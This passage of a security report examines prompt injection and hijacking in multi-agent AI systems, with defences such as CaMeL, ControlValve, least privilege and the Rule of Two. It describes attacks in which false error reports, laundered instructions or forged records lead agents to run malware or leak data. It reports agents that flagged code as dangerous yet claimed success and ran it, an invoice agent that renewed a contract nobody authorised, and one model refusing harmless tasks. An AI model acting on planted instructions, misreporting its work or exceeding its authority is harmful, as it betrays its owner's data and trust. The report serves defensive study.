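The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose models are safer. Small differences within one test don't mean much either. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Their scores on the Gray Swan benchmark still differ by 0.2 percentage points, and Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by only 0.6 points.

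Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a real risk. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. They aren't a random sample, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 could look for situations that Anthropic hadn't thought of. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a shop owner who runs the same model in OpenClaw doesn't necessarily get the same protection.

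According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so the indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. A likely reason is that an attack in the chat openly conflicts with the developer's instructions, while an attack in a web page is mixed in with information the agent needs.

OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both companies released further models in November. The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security company with a product to promote. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is true, the model held up well in other tests but is not immune.

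### From the laboratory to the open web

Success rates measure what happens once an agent meets an attack. To estimate how many agents an attacker will actually hijack, one also needs to know how many pages contain attacks. If agents read *N* pages, a share *q* of the pages carry an injection that fits the agent, and a share *r* of those succeed, then

expected number of successful injections = *N* × *q* × *r*

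The contest and the system cards estimate only *r*, but the risk also depends on *q*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 100,000 carries a suitable injection and that 0.5% of these succeed. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would then encounter a successful injection about once every 55 years, and a million such agents would together encounter about 50 a day. The true value of *q* could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

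Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found one malicious card among the agent cards they collected, about 0.3% of the total. The share among ordinary shop pages is presumably much lower, because agent cards are meant for agents to read.

Many of the attacks that made the news were demonstrations by researchers. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login details, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, could have let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. Such demonstrations prove that an attack can work in a real product, but not that criminals have used it.

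People also apply the label to other problems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research from ten days in July as one shared flaw. In the first, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's mail. The fault was in ordinary program code that failed to check whether a click was real. A programmer can fix that completely, but no one can fix an injection through a web page in the same way.

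Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed theft, but it makes a low *q* less likely to last. Criminals had little reason to write instructions for agents while few people used them, so past rates may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### Whether training can solve the problem

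Organisations that disagree about a solution often have different goals. Some want a guarantee that no text on any page can take control of an agent. Others want attacks to succeed so rarely that users can reasonably ignore the risk, as they mostly do with spam that gets past a filter.

The National Cyber Security Centre argued in a December 2025 post that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that good programming eliminates attacks on databases, because confusing instructions with data is part of how current models work. It advised developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. In a blog post that month, quoted by Fortune, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) describes a later OpenAI defence based on the same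 comparison, which followed attacks that had succeeded half the time.

Anthropic is aiming for the second goal. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it called injection "far from a solved problem" but said it was working towards agents that could do valuable tasks without significant injection risk. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement because a risk can become insignificant without disappearing. After the release of Opus 5, The Decoder went further and suggested that Anthropic may have solved injection for browsers.

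Training makes models more resistant to planted instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models on realistic injections to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. In one email scenario, an attack that keeps revising its text succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may have come from the choice of attacks, because participants had practised on the older model but not the newer one.

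Dziemian and colleagues still don't think training will be enough. Some attacks worked across many scenarios and several families of models, which they say suggests a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. They also cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences easily, even those with reported attack success rates of 0%. They recommend designs that keep outside text away from the decision about what the agent does next.

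The history of broken defences is a good reason to doubt the 0% for Opus 5, but it doesn't prove that the result will fail. Many of the earlier defences were add-ons or small research models, while Anthropic and OpenAI can retrain their main products against every new attack they learn of. A company can fix a weakness in millions of copies of a model at once, which nobody can do with people who fall for scams. Until it does, a text that fools one copy is likely to fool many of the others.

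A long public contest on the current models, with large prizes and attackers who know the defences, would be more informative than another set of fixed tests. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat theirs every quarter with new scenarios. If success rates stayed near zero over several rounds, that would be strong evidence that training can reach the second goal, at least for attacks delivered in a single message. It would not establish the guarantee the National Cyber Security Centre has in mind, because an attack that nobody has tried could still succeed.

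## False trust between agents in the same chain

When one agent in a chain passes on what it read on a web page, the next agent may trust the text more because it comes from another agent. The first agent has usually shortened and reworded the text, often without noting where it came from. The next agent may therefore act on a malicious request that it would have ignored on the page itself.

### Results and status reports

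Agents send the orchestrator status information as well as data such as prices, and the orchestrator uses the status information to decide what happens next. A false error report can therefore cause it to start an agent that had no part in the task and give that agent a job the owner never asked for.

Ignoring status reports would make an orchestrator safer but much less useful. For example, if a competitor moves its prices into a spreadsheet, the orchestrator needs to act on the report that the page has no prices and find an agent that opens spreadsheets. Some reports come from the owner's software, such as a notice that a page took more than 30 seconds to load, while others repeat an explanation that someone wrote on the page. Both can reach the orchestrator as sentences from the same agent.

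### Replacing the rest of the plan

Triedman and colleagues define control-flow hijacking in terms of the sequence of actions that a group of agents carries out. Suppose that an agent reads a document *d* in the *k*-th action of a task. With a harmless document, the run is

*a₁* → … → *aₖ*(*d*) → *aₖ₊₁* → … → *aₙ*

A hijacking document *d′* turns it into

*a₁* → … → *aₖ*(*d′*) → *b₁* → … → *bₘ*

where the attacker has specified the actions *b₁* to *bₘ*. The actions before the document stay the same, and the attacker's sequence lasts until the end of the run.

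A false price is not a hijacking under this definition, because the agents still carry out the same actions. A real error that makes the orchestrator try another agent is not a hijacking either, because nobody outside the chain chose what the orchestrator would do instead. Read strictly, the definition also excludes an attack that adds one action and then lets the task finish.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity, the property that an attacker has to break. A system has this property if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan can contain branches, such as "if the price is missing, try the next page". Outside data may decide which branch the agents take, but it may not add a new one.

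They also show how a faithful report can break this property. A user asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside address. All three agents used CaMeL, a design in which a model writes the agent's plan before any outside text can influence it. The attack went through these steps:

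1. The database agent fetched the records, including the planted instruction, and returned them.
2. The orchestrator had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to the notification agent. Its own plan did not change.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It sent Julie the summary and also emailed the data to the outside address.

None of the three agents was hostile, and each followed its own plan. The stranger's text became an instruction at the last handover, because an agent treats whoever calls it as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Triedman and colleagues describe the agents that pass such requests along as confused deputies, programs that use their legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

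Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that protecting each agent separately is not enough in general. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where each agent can call the ones below it, and assume that users can ask for any combination of the available tools. In every such system with more than one agent, if one tool returns untrusted text, some request will make an agent read that text and then write an instruction based on it to another agent, whose plan then depends on the untrusted text. A particular chain may never receive such a request.

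### The Cornell study of March 2025

Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested hijacking on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran the frameworks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. The user made a harmless request for the agents to look at a web page. The page used a false error report to lead them to a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers had changed the code-running step in each framework so that it recorded the attempt.

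| System | Hijacking through a web page | Older injection texts | User asks for the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen with Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen with an orchestrator but no ledger | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen with a fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The first column gives the paper's averages across models, which range from 45% to 64%. These are probably too low, because a simple mean of the paper's figures for each model is higher for four of the five systems. The rates also varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini ran the program in every trial with AutoGen's fixed order, while Gemini 1.5 Flash ran it in only 2% of trials on MetaGPT.

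AutoGen was still vulnerable when its agents took turns in a fixed order, even though an attacker could not mislead an orchestrator about which agent should act next. The agents that write and run code got a turn in every round, so the attacker only had to influence what they did on that turn.

Triedman and colleagues treat hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, the security company Trail of Bits calls it a variant of prompt injection, a classification that better fits the broad definition of injection. Comparing hijacking with older injection texts is still useful because it shows that a chain can pass a test of familiar injections and fail against a false error report.

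Success rates also depended on the form of the attack. When one web page held both the false report and the program, the rates on AutoGen fell to 19–22%. On CrewAI with GPT-4o, a web attack that stole personal data succeeded in 27% of trials, compared with 62% for one that ran the program. The researchers suggest that the theft was harder because it took more steps.

### When one agent refuses

GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72% of those trials. In the hijacking trials, systems running on the same model tried to run the program 58–90% of the time, so the model's tendency to refuse direct requests gave them little protection.

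In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment that it was dangerous and should not be run, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added a warning to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program.

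A likely explanation is that an orchestrator treats a refusal like any other failed step. It is built to find another way when an agent gets stuck, and it has no separate signal for "this must not happen". Triedman and colleagues describe these runs as individual cases and don't report how often they occurred. A chain could handle refusals better if ordinary program code ended the task after a safety refusal, instead of sending the refusal back to the orchestrator to interpret. But then one overcautious agent could stop a legitimate task.

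In July 2025, Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit. Its published working demonstrations show that the problem was not limited to the three frameworks, but they don't include success rates, so they don't establish how common it was.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the Cornell study are several generations old. Three studies from 2026 test related attacks on newer models, but none repeats the original experiment.

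Peters-Gill and colleagues built a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools of an existing benchmark among two to four specialised agents and adding an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without extra defences, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model itself, because the attacks were not adapted to that model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, which makes it hard to hijack during those tasks.

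*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of specialised agents built with CrewAI, using the same web tasks and tools for both. In one test, an email led to a fake login page. In the other, a shop's checkout failed and a planted forum post offered a false remedy that would give the attacker the user's login session. The table shows how often the attacker got all the information, with 36 trials for each figure.

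| Model | Login details, one agent | Login details, team | Session, one agent | Session, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Splitting the work between agents made GPT-5.4 much worse on the login test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse on the session test. Malla and Siby attribute this to each agent seeing only part of the task. In the session test, the agent that uploaded the file no longer had the information that it contained anything private. GPT-5.2 did better when the work was split, but this was partly because some of its agents wrongly decided that the team lacked a tool it needed, which is not a reliable defence.

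These rates are high partly because the user helped the attacker by telling the agents to visit the link in the email, or to look online for fixes and apply them. The attacks would probably succeed less often if the user gave narrower instructions.

### A weak reader and a strong orchestrator

False information can pass between agents even when they resist instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked two coding agents about 180 invented facts, with the answers in a folder of files. They left the correct records in place and added forged ones. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that all the real records had.

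In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper helper was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the helper was GPT-5.6 Terra. The figures measure how often the forgery changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Test | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model reads and answers | Orchestrator relies on the cheaper model | Orchestrator relies on a copy of itself |
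|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert note | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, forged expert note | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |

Delegating to an equally capable model did almost no harm, so the harm came mainly from having a weaker model read the files. In the test with several forgeries, Opus 5 detected the missing reference line every time it opened the files itself. Haiku's reports mentioned the flaw in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that left it out and 21 of the 96 that mentioned it. A warning in the report helped, but much less than reading the file. The researchers did not control what Haiku included, so other differences between the reports may partly explain why the error rates differed.

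The abstract reports that the strong models made almost no such errors in over 1,000 trials, but this count leaves out forgeries that the models accepted without a helper. GPT-5.6 Sol, working without one, accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 trials. Delegation can make things worse only when the orchestrator would have caught the forgery itself. The researchers also forced the orchestrator to delegate, whereas in normal use it might have checked the files.

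Explicit instructions to the reader failed in every test Wang and Mannby ran. This fits the low attack success rates against the newest models in MultiAgentDojo and suggests that these models have become better at rejecting commands than at detecting false but plausible records.

The result matters for chains with contributed agents because the owner chooses only one of the models. The bicycle shop's orchestrator may run on an excellent model while the publisher of the search agent uses the cheapest one, and the A2A protocol doesn't require the publisher to disclose the model. The owner can at least ask for evidence. In a small test on Claude Code, telling the helper to quote the original record cut the errors from 15 in 40 trials to 3, and a general warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1. With so few trials, the difference between the two remedies could easily be chance.

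### ControlValve

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that checking messages between agents for relevance to the user's task is not enough to prevent hijacking. It proposes a defence, ControlValve, that sets in advance which agents may run after which others.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how it works. Before the task starts, a language model that sees only trusted information draws a graph of the permitted sequences of agents. It also writes a rule in ordinary language for each hand-over. While the task runs, a program checks each hand-over against the graph, and a language model then judges whether its content and context obey the rule. If *E* is the set of permitted hand-overs and *rᵢⱼ* is the rule for passing work from agent *i* to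 agent *j*, then

*i* may call *j* only if (*i*, *j*) is in *E* and *rᵢⱼ* is satisfied

The graph check is strict because it doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is. The four contributed components in the price report could hand off from one component to another in twelve ways, but the report needs only three: search agent to page-reading skill, page-reading skill to analysis agent, and analysis agent to mail tool. If a hostile page tried to get the mail tool to act straight after the page-reading skill, the program would block it.

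The graph would not block a request to the analysis agent, which has to run after the page-reading skill and can run code, so protection there depends on the rule. A rule that the analysis agent may only compare prices should stop a request to install a program, if the model applying the rule recognises what the request would do. A rule that the agent may do "whatever the report requires" would stop very little. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* identifies this as the main weakness of ControlValve, because a model writes both the graph and the rules, and if it makes them too loose, the gap remains for the whole task.

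This protection also prevents the agents from improvising. If a competitor moved its prices into a video, the orchestrator could not call an agent that transcribes videos unless the graph already allowed it. The owner could permit more hand-overs to avoid such failures, but an attacker could also use each of them. Jha and colleagues argue that the safety and usefulness of multi-agent systems fundamentally conflict. The conflict is mild for a task that repeats every Monday, but it would be much worse for an open-ended request to "find out why sales are down", since nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand.

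Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how task success changes under CaMeL, which fixes each agent's plan as a short program. On a benchmark of professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They then closed the security gap between agents by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models. After that change, no attack in MultiAgentDojo succeeded. ControlValve restricts agents differently, so its effect on success rates could be larger or smaller.

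### How instructions could spread

An instruction spreads when an agent that follows it also passes it on to others, through a message, a shared memory or a public post. Suppose that each affected agent's message reaches *k* new agents, and that each of them follows the instruction and passes it on with probability *p*. The average number of new cases from each case is

*R* = *kp*

The spread dies out if *R* is below 1, but above 1 it can grow until most of the agents it can reach have either followed the instruction or ignored it. With 20 readers and a 2% chance for each, *R* is 0.4, and one case leads to an average of fewer than two in total, including itself. With 1,000 readers and the same chance, *R* is 20. A success rate that would be tolerable in a private chain of five agents could therefore be dangerous on a public site.

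The probability *p* is lower than the success rate of an ordinary injection because the agent has to both obey the instruction and reproduce it well enough to work on the next agent. The probability also varies with each agent's model and permissions.

Laboratory studies have shown that harmful instructions can spread between agents. In *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari summarised by Triedman and colleagues, instructions that copied themselves between agents led GPT-4o systems to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues built a simulated company email system in which such instructions passed from one mail assistant to the next and extracted confidential data. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates instructions spreading between separate OpenClaw agents over several steps. It criticises the earlier experiments for using simulated or narrow settings, where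 the spread ended once the text dropped out of an agent's working context.

Shared memory lets an instruction outlast the conversation in which it arrived. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, an agent read a web page and stored an instruction from it as if it were the user's preference, then acted on it when visiting a different page. Trail of Bits recommends limiting memory to predefined values where possible, so that a weather agent, for example, could store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". This works for settings but not for free-form notes.

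False information can spread in the same way. In simulations by Wang and Mannby, one agent misled a second, which then reported its conclusion to a third. Five different models were tested as the third agent, and they repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases in which the second agent had accepted it. When the researchers also gave the third agent the original source, it made no errors. Without that source, the third agent had only the second agent's report, so the result is weak evidence about its judgement. But it shows that adding another agent to review a report is no protection unless that agent can see the evidence.

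### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, is the best-studied place where such spread could happen in public. OpenClaw agents that read it can often also install skills and run commands on their owners' computers. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and people checked a sample of about 400.

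The study classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative (12.88% of all posts) or toxic (3.7%), though the researchers acknowledge that the manipulative category may be too broad. An earlier study cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) classed 27% of about 44,000 posts as harmful, so the figure depends on the definition and the sample.

The malicious category, which is more relevant to security, contained 3,378 posts (1.48%), including attempts to steal account keys, get agents to install untrusted skills or make them run commands. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have had about a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. Not all of these were attacks on agents, as the second-largest group, about 5% of the malicious posts, consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse.

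On 31 January, two Moltbook accounts that one person probably controlled published 7,179 posts, almost 5,000 of them in one minute. Of these posts, 1,884 contained planted instructions for agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. The same two accounts posted every copy, but someone who only counted copies could easily have thought the instruction was spreading from agent to agent. Moltbook had not yet introduced its test to keep out automated posts by humans, and the researchers note that people could get around the test even after it was introduced.

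*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* cites a study that found nearly all active agents on the site became connected within a day, which would help an instruction spread. The same study found that agents mostly broadcast their own posts and seldom replied to each other. That would slow an instruction that spreads through conversations, but not one that agents read and repeat in new posts.

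10a Labs measured how many harmful posts agents could have read but did not try to measure how many agents obeyed them. Its data therefore show large-scale exposure but no confirmed case of an agent following a malicious post and passing it on. To confirm one, researchers would need records from the agents showing what each one read, did next and then posted. Moltbook's public data include only the posts, and a human could have written any of them.

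## Permissions passed along a chain

The harm an agent can do after following a planted instruction depends on its authority, the set of actions that other programs will carry out at its request. An agent that can only look up weather forecasts will do little damage even if a hostile page misleads it completely. If it can also send mail from its owner's account, anyone who controls the agent can send mail from that account too.

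### Least privilege and ambient authority

The rule of least privilege is that each program should have only the authority its job requires. Agents on personal computers often break this rule because much of their authority is ambient, meaning they have it just by running as the user. The page-reading skill can open the bicycle shop's tax records because the owner's agent runs under the owner's account, even though nobody decided to give the skill that access.

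Ambient authority also makes ordinary bugs more dangerous. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) catalogued 24 flaws in MCP software and traced 18 to poor input checking and four to inadequate access control. One flaw was in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The flaw let an attacker run commands with all the server's rights, which typically included access to the developer's files and credentials. Those broad rights made the mistake critical. Anthropic has since fixed the input check.

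In the price report, most parts have far more authority than the report requires:

| Part | What the report requires | What the part can also do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Start the other parts and pass on their results | Run any command and open any file as the owner |
| Search agent | Search for five competitors' product pages | Nothing on the owner's computer |
| Page-reading skill | Fetch pages from five websites | Anything the owner's agent can do |
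| Analysis agent | Read the shop's selling prices and compare them | Read purchase costs and other files, and use the network |
| Mail tool | Send one message a week to three people | Read the mailbox and write to anyone |

The purchase costs are the easiest unneeded data to remove. A comparison of selling prices doesn't need them, so the owner could give the analysis agent a copy of the price list without that column. This helps only if the orchestrator and the page-reading skill can't open the original file, and at present they both can.

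### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of misused authority. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It belonged to Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there.

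Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, the term that Triedman and colleagues apply to agents that pass on a stranger's requests. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. He says the compiler couldn't just reject certain file names, because some users could legitimately write to that directory and the programmers would have had to update the list of forbidden names whenever someone added another sensitive file.

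Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit their holder to use it. Users would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't hand one over.

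An agent is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler's code kept debugging output separate from statistics and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which one it was writing. A language model can mistake a stranger's instruction for the owner's, and requiring it to specify whose authority it is using would not help after that mistake. Capabilities can still help because they limit what a misled model can do. If the owner's agent can send mail only through a function that always writes to the same three colleagues, a hostile page can't make it write to anyone else.

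Authority can be misused without a confused deputy, as when the publisher of postmark-mcp copied customers' emails on purpose. Better checks on who was asking for each email would not have prevented this. Users could have protected themselves only by giving the server less mail or by not installing the version that copied it.

### Who is calling, for whom, and within what limits

An agent or tool that receives a request has to check who is calling, whose authority the caller is using, and whether that authority covers the requested action. Suppose the owner's agent asks the mail tool to send Monday's report to a fourth address. The agent's account key shows that it is using the owner's authority, but the tool should still refuse because the owner authorised messages to only three colleagues. A tool that checks only the key will send the message.

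An action can fall within numerical limits and still be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it in order to keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but processing invoices doesn't include signing a new contract. No attacker is involved and every component allows the payment, yet the company never authorised it.

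Establishing whose authority applies gets harder when a request passes through several agents. Suppose that *A₀* gives a task to *A₁*, which passes part of it to *A₂*. *A₂* can verify that the request came from *A₁*, but the permission came from *A₀*. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may pass on at most the authority the delegator holds for the task:

Scope(*A₀*) ⊇ Scope(*A₁*) ⊇ Scope(*A₂*)

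If the owner lets the orchestrator write to three colleagues, the orchestrator may let another agent write to all three or to one of them, but not to a customer. The orchestrator might hold a key to the whole mailbox, but it is permitted to use only a small part of that access for the price report, and it should pass on no more than that part.

A dishonest delegator will ignore the rule, so the receiving agent, *A₂*, has to check that it was followed. To do that, *A₂* needs reliable information about what *A₀* originally allowed.

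### The lethal trifecta

A chain can be dangerous even if every part follows least privilege. Suppose the owner wants the report to show profit margins, so the analysis agent needs the purchase costs after all. The page-reading skill reads strangers' text but can no longer open the shop's files. The analysis agent reads the purchase costs but has no network access, and the mail tool sends messages but doesn't read web pages. No part could steal the costs for a competitor by itself. But the orchestrator passes text between them, so an instruction on a competitor's page can reach an agent that sees the costs and can start the mail tool.

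Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives this combination its name. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside that an attacker could use to steal the data. If *Pᵢ* is the set of these properties that component *i* has, a cautious owner can treat the chain as having

*P*(chain) = *P₁* ∪ *P₂* ∪ … ∪ *Pₙ*

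The owner should therefore repeat the check with every installation, since a new component can supply the missing property. The check sometimes gives a false alarm, because a chain may have all three properties but no way for the untrusted text to influence the part that handles private data.

Ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. Willison points out that data can leave through any web request, a request to load an image, or a link that the user clicks. In the price report, the search agent sends its queries to its publisher's server, so data could leave in those queries even if the mail tool is limited to three addresses.

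A single component can also have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. He notes that vendors usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but can't do this for users who combine tools themselves.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three properties. That is no longer accurate for the best models, given how rarely attacks succeeded in their recent tests. His advice to avoid the combination is still useful because it limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack.

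### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an example in which an attacker uses a spam message to try to make an email assistant leak its owner's private data. The developer could block the theft at any of three steps by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

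The Rule of Two covers more than the trifecta because it includes harmful actions as well as stolen data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, commenting as simonw (2025), objected that the rule still treats one dangerous pair of abilities as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. For example, a hostile page might get a shopping agent to submit a supplier's order form in the shop's name. Willison acknowledged that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

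Another objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?* argues that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Many ordinary office tasks involve reading customer records and outside messages, then sending a reply. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses fit the rule badly, especially background jobs that human approval would disrupt. The version of Monday's report with profit margins is one such job.

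This objection is strong against agents that do everything in one session, but some tasks can be split. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal data. For the price report, an agent could collect competitors' prices first, then disconnect from the network and calculate margins. The owner would still need a restricted way to deliver the result.

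Dividing the task works only if the owner also controls what passes from one session to the next. A fresh session clears the model's context, but it doesn't delete files or stored memories. If the collecting agent saves a competitor's whole page and the analysis agent opens it later, the untrusted text still reaches the analysis agent. Meta warns that following the rule is not enough protection and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the remaining risks.

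### How agents use access tokens

An agent often proves its authority to an online service with an access token, a string of characters that a login service issues once the user has approved a request. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them. MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. In the usual case, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

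1. The owner's agent contacts a protected MCP server. The server refuses the request and tells the agent how to find its login service. It should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
2. The agent opens the login service in the owner's browser and states which MCP server it wants to use.
3. The owner approves, and the login service issues a token for that server and those scopes.
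4. The agent attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server.

The mail tool's server also needs access to the owner's mailbox, which another company runs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the owner's agent, though that would be simplest. The server has to obtain a separate token from the mail company's login service.

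Forwarding a token hides who acted. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the mail company's log might then attribute a request to a different source instead of the server that forwarded it. If someone stole the purchase costs, investigators might not be able to tell whether the owner's agent or the mail tool sent the message. Forwarding can also bypass limits that the server places on its clients. And if several services accept the same token, a thief who breaks into one can use the token to access the others.

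A separate token prevents this mix-up but doesn't necessarily record the chain of delegation. The mail company sees only the owner's name if the token uses impersonation, but also sees the program acting for the owner if it uses delegation. OAuth has had an extension that supports both kinds of token exchange since 2020, but MCP servers don't have to use it. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, says this is where "every enterprise integration is currently improvising".

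OpenAI recommends starting with a token for the task that is tied to the user who requested it and the program carrying it out. The agent then exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived ones, each for a particular resource and action. For example, the owner's agent could receive a token for Monday's report and exchange it for one that permits sending a single message. A thief who stole the narrower token could do little with it, and only until it expired.

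Short lifetimes matter because authority is hard to withdraw. OpenAI warns that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service has already received, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. An owner who notices a problem may therefore have to end the task and cancel the credential.

An MCP server can also become a confused deputy through its handling of logins. Some servers connect many client programs to one outside service under a single shared ID. Once a user has approved a legitimate client, the outside service may store that approval and not ask the user again when an attacker's client requests access. MCP requires these servers to get the user's consent separately for each client.

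### What MCP and A2A leave optional

The strictest rules in MCP apply only to servers that choose to support authorisation:

| Matter | MCP specification of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asking callers for any authorisation | Optional |
| Checking that a token is meant for this server | Required if the server supports authorisation |
| Forwarding a client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
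| Issuing short-lived tokens | Recommended |
| Recording the full chain of delegation | Not specified |
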